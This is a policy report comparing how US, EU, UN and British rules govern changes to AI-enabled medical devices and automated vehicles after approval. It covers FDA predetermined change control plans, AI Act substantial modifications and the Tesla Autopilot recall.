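Machinery law lets a machine's behaviour change within limits that the maker has tested. Medical device regulators have developed another method, starting in the United States. When a maker applies to sell a device, it can also describe certain future changes, and the regulator then approves the device and the changes together.

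### The problem that US regulators described in 2019

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself decides whether most moderate- and high-risk devices may be sold, whereas the EU leaves this to notified bodies. The riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective. Most others need only *510(k) clearance*, which requires the maker to show that the device is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the maker can file a *De Novo* request, which asks the FDA to classify it as a new type.

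Each route ends with a decision about one version of the product. The maker of a cleared device has to apply again if it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. These rules work well for a hip implant whose maker changes the alloy once in ten years. But a company that retrains its tumour-marking model every three months might need four applications a year. It could avoid them if it kept selling the old model, even if the new one misses fewer tumours.

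In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper on this problem and proposed the *predetermined change control plan*. The plan is approved with the device and lists later changes the maker may make without a new application. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on the subject, criticises the older approach for assuming that a system stays the same throughout its life, because AI models change as they receive new data. Only adaptive models change in this way, but makers of locked models have much the same problem because they also want to release better versions.

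The FDA authorized the first plans before it issued its main guidance on them, according to the law firm Covington (2026), so the agency initially made its policy one device at a time. In December 2022, Congress gave the plans a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

Under that section of the U.S. Code, a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot get an unsafe or ineffective device authorised by promising to improve it later. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

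The law also lets makers use only the version that the FDA originally authorised as a predicate, not a version later changed under a plan. Otherwise, a competitor could win clearance by comparing its product with a version that the FDA had never examined.

### What a plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts, and the current 2025 edition keeps all three. Neither edition is binding, but a manufacturer that takes another approach must still satisfy the statute.

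The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker must state whether people or software will carry out each change, how often it expects to update the device, and whether every customer will get the same version. A plan can allow different versions for different hospitals if the maker explains which local conditions would justify them.

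The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It describes how the maker will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people who train the model. The test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. The protocol also lists which parts of the software may change during retraining and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.

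The protocol also sets the performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which makes it harder for small losses in performance to add up unnoticed. If a new version misses a pass mark because of the change itself, the maker must record the failure and must not release that version. Finally, the protocol covers how the maker will install updates, inform users, monitor results and, where possible, go back to an earlier version.

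In the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then considers all the changes together, because changes that are harmless alone can cause problems in combination. For example, making the software more sensitive and also connecting it to a scanner with noisier images could produce far more false alarms than either change would alone.

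The FDA also wants manufacturers to tell users in the labelling that the device has a plan for future changes. A hospital would then know that an update might change how well the software performs.

### What a plan can and cannot cover

The FDA says three kinds of change may suit a plan. The first is improving performance on the same type of input from the same patients. The second is adding new sources of that input, such as another scanner model, or a limited new input, such as the patient's age. The third is improving performance for a subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA has already authorised the device.

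The device must keep its intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to the *indications for use* (the condition and patients the device is for) too difficult to judge in advance, though it may make an exception for a change that only specifies use with an additional device or component. Minor changes don't belong in a plan, because a maker can already introduce them by documenting them in its own records.

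The guidance illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices.

| Device | The plan covers | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm software for intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with nearly the same sensitivity | Predicting a crisis before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Phones whose cameras meet a set minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
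| Ventilator software | Better settings for patients with one condition | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |
| X-ray software that checks feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

In the ventilator example, which is the strictest, the plan listed the improvement, but the maker could not use the reference standard in its protocol (the agreed way of deciding the right answer for each test case), so it has to apply again. If a change is not in the plan, the ordinary rules on device changes determine whether the maker needs to apply. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), refers makers to a flowchart in the current guidance for deciding this.

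If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", terms in US law for products that are illegal to sell. The FDA can then have the device seized or ask a court to stop its sale. The FDA also expects most changes to the plan itself to need a new application.

### A new scanner and a new group of patients

Suppose the FDA has cleared the tumour-marking software for adult lung scans taken on three scanner models. In the original tests, the software found 90% of confirmed tumours. Its plan lets the maker add scanners of the same type if their images meet a minimum resolution. For each new scanner, the maker must show with 95% confidence that the software finds at least 88% of tumours, without more false alarms.

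A hospital then buys a fourth model, whose images have a different contrast. The maker retrains the software on scans from the new machine and tests it on 1,000 scans with confirmed tumours from hospitals that supplied no training data. The software finds tumours in 91% of these scans. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 93%, so the software passes. With only 100 scans, the interval for the same score would extend down to about 85%, and the maker could not release the update.

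The maker also checks that the new version still works on the three older scanners. It then updates the instructions, tells its customers about the change and keeps the evidence in its own records. It does not send the FDA an application.

The plan helps only if the maker knows about the new scanner. If the hospital connects it without asking the maker, the result is drift, and the protocol is not used.

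A year later, a children's hospital asks for the software. The FDA cleared it for adults, so the maker has to submit a new application, even if its tests on children's scans go well. It probably couldn't have included children in the original plan, because that would have changed the indications for use. In the new application, the maker summarises the changes it has already made under the plan, including the fourth scanner. The FDA does not intend to review those changes again, but it needs to know how the current version performs.

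The result would be different for a subgroup of adults, such as people with emphysema, if the maker had too few of their scans at the start. The maker could have listed better performance for these patients in its plan and then released the improvement without asking the regulator. If the plan did not mention it, the maker would have to apply before advertising better results for them, even though the software was already cleared for their use.

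### What the FDA has authorised so far

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, with the latest decision dated 29 June, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. The total at the end of 2025 was 1,451. The true number of AI-enabled devices is probably higher, because the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive.

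A minority of these devices have plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where plans have an obvious use in covering new scanners. No comparable count appears to exist for 2025 or 2026. The share among all 1,614 devices is probably lower than 16.7%, since many predate the 2022 law.

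Little research has been published on how the plans work in practice. One documented case is Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update the maker carried out under the plan in its original De Novo authorisation. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly rules out). It also had to perform no worse than the earlier version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. This is a good example of a controlled update, but Fibresolve is a locked model, so the case provides little evidence about devices that learn in use.

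It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that learns continuously. Its guidance covers such devices, and the FDA says it "will consider" plans with automatic updates. It suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go, much like the limits on learning in EU machinery law. But the guidance does not name an authorised device of this kind, and all its examples are hypothetical.

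Generative AI, which produces text or images, is a harder case. No device on the list used it as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate such devices. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FDA's discussion paper covers the possibility that a device changes because another company has updated the language model inside it. The options for handling such a change range from the maker recording it in its own quality system to the FDA authorising it before it takes effect. One possible mechanism is a plan approved in advance.

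An ordinary plan probably would not cover the emergency-queue software that relies on a supplier's model, because the maker would have to describe a change that it does not control and may not hear about in advance. The maker could promise to test every new model before using it, but only if the supplier kept the old one available in the meantime.

Covington expects formal policy on generative AI to take months or years. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has put draft guidance on its priority list for fiscal year 2027. The same list includes final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle, which has existed as a draft since January 2025. The agency has also proposed, in separate draft guidance, extending change control plans to devices in general.

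### Changes under EU device law

EU device law does not yet provide for such plans. Under Annex IX to the Medical Device Regulation, makers of devices in the highest risk class must get their notified body's approval before making any planned change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the device needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. For most devices in the middle classes, the notified body certifies the maker's quality system and checks a sample of the technical files. The maker must report plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers.

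According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), an update to an AI device may count as a significant change under device law and as a substantial modification under the AI Act. Either can lead to a new assessment. The paper, co-written by an employee of the device maker Philips, reports that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to leave their models unchanged after release. Patients may then get an older model for longer, though some makers would probably have left their models unchanged anyway to keep them predictable.

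In 2025, the EU's AI Board and its Medical Device Coordination Group published non-binding joint guidance, usually cited as MDCG 2025-6, on the AI Act and medical device law. It explains how to carry out the single assessment that covers both laws but, as Freyer and colleagues point out, does not remove the overlap between them. The AI Act exempts certain planned changes from a new assessment, but that exemption cannot remove a separate duty under device law, so a maker may still need its notified body's approval for a planned update.

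The European Commission's reform proposal of December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would close much of this gap. It would add predetermined change control plans to Annex IX, alongside its better-known plan to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act. A maker would submit the change control plan with its application and could then make the changes it describes without a new authorisation. The fourth scanner in the example above could therefore reach EU hospitals much as it could reach US ones, but a version for children would probably still need a new assessment. Parliament and the Council had not adopted the proposal when Freyer and colleagues described the negotiations in late August 2026.

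Even if the EU proposal passes, its plans may work differently from the American ones. The FDA is a single authority and can apply one policy to every plan, but the EU has many notified bodies, and makers choose among them. If some bodies accept broader plans than others, makers have a reason to choose the most generous. Freyer and colleagues recommend that the Commission and the Coordination Group issue guidance on how to use the plans, what evidence and monitoring a change outside the plan needs, and when such a change should lead to a new assessment.

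The same proposal would create regulatory sandboxes for medical devices, where makers could test adaptive software. Freyer and colleagues welcome the sandboxes but note that they are temporary and tied to single projects. A sandbox could produce evidence about a device that keeps learning, but it would not give the maker a route to sell that device widely.

Other countries have similar schemes. Since 2020, Japan's IDATEN system has let makers agree a plan for later improvements with the regulator and then notify it of each change as they make it. Health Canada accepts change control plans in licence applications for devices that use machine learning. In September 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a draft that describes a plan with nearly the same three parts as the FDA's (IMDRF, 2025). If countries adopt it, a maker may be able to write one plan for several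 markets, though each regulator could still reject particular changes.

### Objections to the plans

Approving a vague plan, such as one that says only that the maker will "improve accuracy with new data", would permit almost any change. The FDA therefore asks for specific changes, each linked to a test and a pass mark. It can ask the maker to revise a weak plan, and if the problems remain, it can authorise the device once the maker has withdrawn the plan. These safeguards are sensible, but their strength depends on figures that the guidance leaves blank. In the intensive care example, the new version's sensitivity may fall short of the original's by a margin given only as "z%".

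Outsiders have few ways to check how strict the completed plans are. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will learn about updates. But makers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the recommendation is not binding.

Public summaries often omit other voluntary details. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of 168 devices from 2024, found that only 45.8% of the summaries gave any information on patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 15.5% covered race or ethnicity. A doctor may therefore be unable to find out from the public record whether an update was tested on patients like theirs.

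The maker also tests its own updates, and the FDA does not see the results before release. Defenders of the plans can answer that the maker must produce the same evidence as it would for a new application and keep it on file for FDA inspectors. The FDA also judges the test methods before the maker knows the results, which makes it harder for the maker to pick a flattering test than if it chose the method when each update was ready. But an inspector may find a mistake only after the software has misdiagnosed patients.

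Freyer and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that the plans allow too little. A maker can include only changes that it foresees when it applies, and in the US its flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. The plans do not suit models that keep learning without a fixed end point, or AI agents that look up answers in a database such as PubMed, a large index of medical research. An agent's answers may change whenever someone adds a study to the database, even though the model itself has not changed.

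A regulator can approve a change in advance only if it knows roughly what the change will be. A plan for changes to a learning system might still work if the maker can set firm boundaries and show that the device is safe everywhere within them. Otherwise, approving the plan would mean trusting the maker to judge safety on its own, which authorisation before sale exists to prevent.

A more basic objection is that a plan mostly ensures that later versions perform as well as the first, so it is only as good as the tests of the first version. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for clinical research on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to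 hospital.

Software that marks tumours accurately may well help patients even if no such trial has been done, and few would expect a trial for software that only sharpens images. But for a device that influences treatment, a plan could require evidence of its effects on patients as well as its accuracy. The FDA's ventilator example requires the manufacturer to check new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events before releasing them.

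## How do vehicle rules handle software that changes on the road?

European vehicle law mostly handles software updates one at a time, whereas a medical device regulator can agree to certain changes in advance under a change control plan. Before a carmaker sends new software to cars on the road, it must work out whether the change affects anything that an authority has approved. If it does, the carmaker may have to go back to that authority. The United States has no such step because no authority there approves cars before they are sold.

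### Who has to watch the road?

Many of Europe's technical rules for cars come from a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, as CTV News explains. The EU, Japan and the United Kingdom are parties, but the United States, Canada and China instead work through a separate 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to recognize each other's approvals.

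The rules differ mainly in what they expect of the person in the driver's seat.

| Rule | What it covers | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance | The driver, at all times |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways | The system, but the driver must take over when asked |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in three uses | The system |
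| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving in general | The system, in some designs with a driver as backup |

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has been in force since September 2024. It applies to features such as adaptive cruise control and automated lane changes, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). A car with such a feature must check that the driver is paying attention and warn them if they are not. The regulation also has a chapter on monitoring these systems in use.

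Under Regulation 157, the driver may look away while the car keeps to its lane. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop on its own. UNECE first capped the speed at 60 km/h and later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

### When does an update need a new approval?

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers vehicle software updates, and the EU has made it part of whole-vehicle approval. A carmaker must first get a certificate for its *software update management system*, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. The certificate lasts at most three years.

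The maker must assess and record whether each update affects an approved system. The maker checks whether entries in the approval file need changing, whether earlier test results still describe the car, and whether any new or altered function affects the approval. The general rules for amending approvals then determine what happens next. For the EU, these rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). The examples in this table are hypothetical.

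| Effect of the update | What the maker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on approved systems | Only its own record | A new layout for the music player |
| Changes the approval file, but needs no new tests | A *revision* of the approval | A corrected description of a sensor's software |
| Needs new tests, or changes the certificate | An *extension* of the approval | A retrained model for recognising lane markings |
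| Too large for an extension | A new approval | Letting the driver look away in a car approved only for driver assistance |

The maker also gives the approved software an identification number, which an inspector can compare with the approval. The number changes only if an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one, so two cars with the same number may still run slightly different code. Not every UN regulation provides for such a number yet. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add consistent provisions on software identification and updates to 13 of them. UN experts were still reviewing the plan in September 2026.

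Over-the-air updates must meet further conditions. If the installation fails, the car must return to the earlier version or to a safe state. The battery must hold enough power to complete the installation, and the maker must tell the owner what the update is for. If installing the update during a journey could be dangerous, the car must not be drivable until the installation is finished.

The weak point is that the maker classifies its own update. An authority can find a wrong classification when it audits the maker's records, but by then the software may have been on the road for months. Classification is also harder for a trained model than for ordinary code. An engineer who corrects one line of a braking program can usually say which tests it affects. Retraining may slightly change how a model responds to every image, including those unrelated to the reason for the update, so the maker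 can't be sure any earlier test result still holds without rerunning the test.

### What the EU asks of a driverless vehicle

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that need no driver within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or while parking themselves in a car park. At first the EU approved only limited numbers of these vehicles. An amendment in March 2026 lifted that limit for automated parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

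The maker must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service. A footnote suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, though makers may use a different measure if they can justify it. No maker can drive enough hours before sale to measure a rate that low directly. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles running ten hours a day would take about two years and nine months to reach ten million hours.

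Other requirements are easier to test. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

For a car that cuts in ahead, the regulation uses a formula. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

*v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

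where *v* is the difference in speed, *β* the strongest braking (6 m/s² if all passengers wear seat belts), *ρ* the 0.1 seconds that the system needs to start braking, and *τ* the 0.3 seconds that the brakes need to reach full force. If the vehicle is travelling 60 km/h faster than the car in front, the result is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

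A fixed limit like this is useful when software changes. If a new, larger model took half a second to start braking, the vehicle would need 2.04 seconds, and a track test at the limit would reveal the problem. The vehicle must also respond to a police officer's hand signals, but no such formula exists for judging whether it interprets them correctly.

Before a vehicle enters service, the approval authority examines the maker's safety concept, audits its safety management, runs its own tests of the most relevant situations, checks whether the maker's simulations are credible, and reviews how the maker will report on vehicles in use. It checks the maker's documents through "targeted spot checks". Once satisfied, it accepts the remaining risk for the vehicle's entry into service, but the maker stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life. The vehicle must also record events such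 as collisions and emergency braking, along with the software version running at the time.

### The UN's new regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems in two nearly identical texts, Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 agreement. CTV News reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour.

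Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations' formal notice of 30 July (2026) gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation binds nobody directly. Each country decides through its own procedures how much to adopt, and gives written reasons if it cannot adopt the rule, as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

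A company that wants approval for a robotaxi has to define the conditions in which the taxi may drive itself, called its *operational design domain*. The domain might be certain city streets, by day or night, but not in snow. The company then needs four main kinds of evidence, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft.

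The company's *safety management system* comes first because the company has to run it from development until the last taxi leaves service. The system covers who may approve a software release, how engineers report a hazard and what managers do about it. The company's own auditors and outsiders check it periodically.

The main part of the application is the *safety case*, a structured argument that the taxi is free from unreasonable risk. The company might claim that the taxi can cope with children running out between parked cars. It would explain why lower speeds and its choice of sensors make that true, and support the explanation with test results. An assessor can then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking whether the test dummies were as small as a four-year-old.

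The test results come from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a dangerous situation, but it is of little use if simulated rain doesn't affect simulated cameras the way real rain affects real ones. The company must therefore show how well its simulator matches reality, and the authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

After approval, the company has to monitor its taxis, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authority. It updates the safety case with what it learns. The taxis must also store data about automated driving in a standard format that investigators can read.

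The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", with no numerical threshold. GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle rules, summarises draft guidance that would let makers choose how to apply it. One company might compare its crash rate with that of selected human drivers, while another might model how a good driver would react in each situation. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

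The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the draft but objected to this vagueness, arguing that nobody can yet measure the human benchmark and that the rules do not define how much validation is enough. It also called the requirement that the system "shall not cause collisions" unachievable. Carmakers have an interest in lighter duties, but the first two points would also be problems for an approval authority. Two competent authorities could read the same safety case and disagree, and under the 1958 agreement the stricter one would have to accept the other's approval.

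The Alliance also found it unclear how a maker should handle changes to the operating conditions after certification. If the robotaxi company teaches its model to drive in snow, the original safety case no longer covers everything the taxi does. The regulation's drafters plan to work on updates in the next phase. Their list for that phase, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes thresholds for system updates, software that adapts its own parameters, and end-to-end AI. The group is due to start the phase on 7 December 2026 and to deliver proposals by January 2029.

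End-to-end AI is a single model that does the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan warned the group in October that investigators may struggle to find out why such a system caused an accident. End-to-end AI also undermines the method of Regulation 156, which depends on telling approved functions apart from the rest of the software, because every retraining of the model affects the approved system.

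The Netherlands has proposed another solution, an audited *AI management system* that would cover a maker's data, training, testing and change control. The authority would save time by not re-approving each model update, but it would be judging the company's procedures and trusting them to produce a safe model every time.

### Self-certification and the Autopilot recall

US carmakers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which by law must be objective. That requirement suits brakes and seat belts better than a model's decisions in traffic. No federal standard yet covers automated driving itself. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new guidance, which will be voluntary.

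The regulator's main power is over defects. A maker must recall and fix, free of charge, any vehicle with a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the vehicle meets every standard. NHTSA usually opens a preliminary evaluation, moves to a fuller engineering analysis if the evidence warrants, and then presses the maker to act. The maker doesn't need permission for an ordinary software update, but in October 2021 NHTSA told Tesla that an update that fixes a safety defect counts as a recall, so the maker has to notify the regulator and owners.

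Tesla's Autopilot depends on the driver as much as the software. Its Autosteer function keeps the car in its lane while the driver watches the road. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot after 11 crashes since January 2018 at scenes where police, fire or other emergency crews were working.

The December 2023 recall covered just over two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. In its filing, Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air update that made visual warnings more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added checks when drivers used it away from motorways, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

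When NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024, it reported 467 relevant crashes. Foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. The agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on attention were too weak for a system that let drivers do so much, and that its name could lead people to overestimate it.

On the same day, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update was good enough. Updated cars had continued to crash, and NHTSA's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In a letter to Tesla in May, NHTSA cited 20 crashes of updated cars and said its researchers could not find that the update had changed when driver warnings began.

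Crashes after an update do not prove that the update failed, since even an improved system would have some. But the case shows the limits of a quick remedy. Tesla could update two million cars within weeks without any garage visits, and the regulator had to start testing the fix after its release. An authority that had to approve the update would have asked for evidence that it made drivers pay more attention.

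### Tesla's supervised driving system in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does more than Autopilot, including driving on city streets, but the driver remains responsible. Tesla began offering the system to any North American buyer in late 2022, when it was called a beta, but needed approval before offering it in Europe.

Regulation 171 covered only some of the functions of Tesla's FSD. For the rest, according to *Tesla says Europe could finally get FSD in 2026*, Tesla sought an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation. That article lets an authority approve new technology that does not fit existing rules if the maker shows that it is at least as safe. The approval is provisional and valid only in the country that grants it. Other member states can accept it, and a vote of the member states decides whether it applies throughout the EU. If the Commission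 refuses authorisation, the authority must revoke the provisional approval after six months.

Tesla sought approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) from the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. In November 2025, Tesla announced that the RDW had committed to approving the system in early 2026, but the RDW disputed this, as Levin (2025) reports in *Tesla Claims Full Self-Driving Is Coming to Europe Soon. Regulators Say Nope*. The approval came in April 2026, after more than a year and a half of work. The RDW judged the system safer than other driver assistance because of its "continuous strict monitoring of the driver", as Juurikas (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) officially approved in Netherlands*. NHTSA had found driver monitoring to be Autopilot's main weakness.

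After questions in the Dutch parliament, the vehicle authority RDW described its method in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had analysed data from cars driven in Europe, including recent Teslas without FSD Supervised, and collected its own data. It also continues to monitor the system on the road. This matters because comparing Teslas with and without the system can mislead if people mostly use it on easier journeys.

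Other countries were less convinced. When the Dutch presented their case to the EU's vehicle committee in May, Nordic officials asked about speeding, winter safety and whether the system's name misleads buyers, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026). The committee did not vote. The question about winter is fair, because a system can perform well on Dutch roads but badly in the snow of northern Finland.

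Tesla had hoped for EU-wide approval of its FSD software by the summer (The Next Web, 2026). By September, six member states had cleared it, and the committee was due to vote in October. It is unclear whether that vote took place, so only the national approvals are confirmed. Meanwhile, the same car can behave differently after it crosses a border, as The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* notes. Because the software is already in Teslas across Europe, Tesla could switch it on within weeks of a favourable vote.

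### Great Britain's two stages

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates authorising a vehicle to drive itself from supervising how it behaves afterwards. The vehicle still needs ordinary type approval. The government can then authorise it if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, it must be able to drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it, in the places and circumstances that the authorisation specifies.

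Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the maker or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when properly asked. If no one in the vehicle has that role, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

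Once vehicles are in use, the government must monitor and report on their performance against published safety principles. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". If a car starts to run red lights after an update, officials can demand information, fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Separate inspectors can investigate the causes of an incident without assigning blame. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, and managers can be personally liable.

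The American regulator generally has to establish a defect before it can force a remedy, whereas the British regulator can check whether the vehicle still passes the test for its authorisation. The British Act does not fully separate authorisation from later checks, because it gives both tasks to the same minister, who might hesitate to admit that an authorisation was a mistake. The scheme is also untried. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, and the detailed regulations still have to settle how companies will handle updates.

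### What each approach catches, and what it costs

Type approval is good at catching designs that are flawed from the start, such as those with weak driver monitoring or slow braking, but worse at predicting how people will behave after months of trusting a system. European authorities had also approved Autopilot, under older steering rules that limited some of its functions, so prior approval alone does not prevent the kind of misuse that NHTSA found. Under mutual recognition, a problem that one authority misses can also spread to dozens of countries.

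Requiring approval first delays the release of new software. The first European approval of Tesla's supervised system, in the Netherlands, came more than three years after its general release in North America, partly because Regulation 171 did not yet exist. Whether the delay prevented deaths or led to more of them depends on how safe the system was in those years. Six months before the Dutch approval, NHTSA had opened an investigation into the American version after reports of cars running red lights and driving into the wrong lane. Approval can also delay safety fixes. If a retrained model would prevent a certain kind of crash but needs an extension of the approval, European drivers keep the older model until the authority has finished its review.

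Self-certification adds almost no delay before sale, and it gives the regulator evidence from millions of real journeys. But the public bears the risk while that evidence accumulates. The Autopilot recall came 28 months after the investigation began and nearly six years after the first crash that prompted the investigation. Sending the software update took a small fraction of that time, so sending it faster would have helped very little.

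Britain's approach could catch a bad design before authorisation and a bad update soon after release, if officials receive the right data and are willing to suspend a popular service. Companies would have to wait for authorisation as well as type approval, and bear the continuing cost of supervision. A suspension can also be much more disruptive than a recall by update, because the regulator may have to take a whole fleet off the road while the company works out what its new model is doing.

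## When does a changed AI system need a new assessment?

Under vehicle rules, a carmaker compares each software update with a particular approval. The AI Act applies one test to every kind of high-risk AI system. For Section A products, such as medical devices, that test will apply from August 2028.

### The AI Act's test

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change to an AI system, after it is on the market or in use, that the provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for the system, usually the maker) did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same hospital keeps using the system.

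A change can affect an AI system's compliance without making the system non-compliant. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes changes that make a system meet the requirements "to a different degree" and so alter its risks. On that reading, a retrained model that finds more tumours overall could need a new assessment if it also raises more false alarms. The AI Act's *Recital 128* is broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Recitals only help courts to interpret a law, so the wording of the article should prevail where the two differ.

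Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires this description to be detailed and to include the technical means of keeping the system compliant as it changes.

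Read literally, this exemption doesn't cover a locked model. But the definition of "substantial modification" has much the same effect for a locked model, because it excludes any change that the maker planned in the initial assessment. The definition doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be, so the maker of a locked model would be wise to follow Annex IV anyway.

As CERRE points out, the maker has a strategic choice about how many possible future changes to cover in the first assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start, because the maker must produce evidence for changes it may never make. A narrow one is cheaper, but the maker may have to return to its notified body after every significant update.

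Under the European Commission's Blue Guide, a maker that needs a new assessment can reuse earlier tests and documents for anything the change has not affected. This helps a company that has replaced one sensor more than one that has retrained a whole model.

### How the triggers differ between laws

| Law | What triggers a new assessment or approval | Does planning the change in advance help? |
|---|---|---|
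| AI Act | A change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Yes, if the initial assessment covered it |
| Machinery Regulation | A physical or digital change that adds a hazard or increases a risk, and so requires certain new protective measures | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A change that affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose | Probably, if the original risk assessment anticipated the risks |
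| Medical device law, highest risk class | A planned change that could affect safety, performance or conditions of use | Not yet |
| UN vehicle software rules | An update that changes the approval file or calls for new tests | No |

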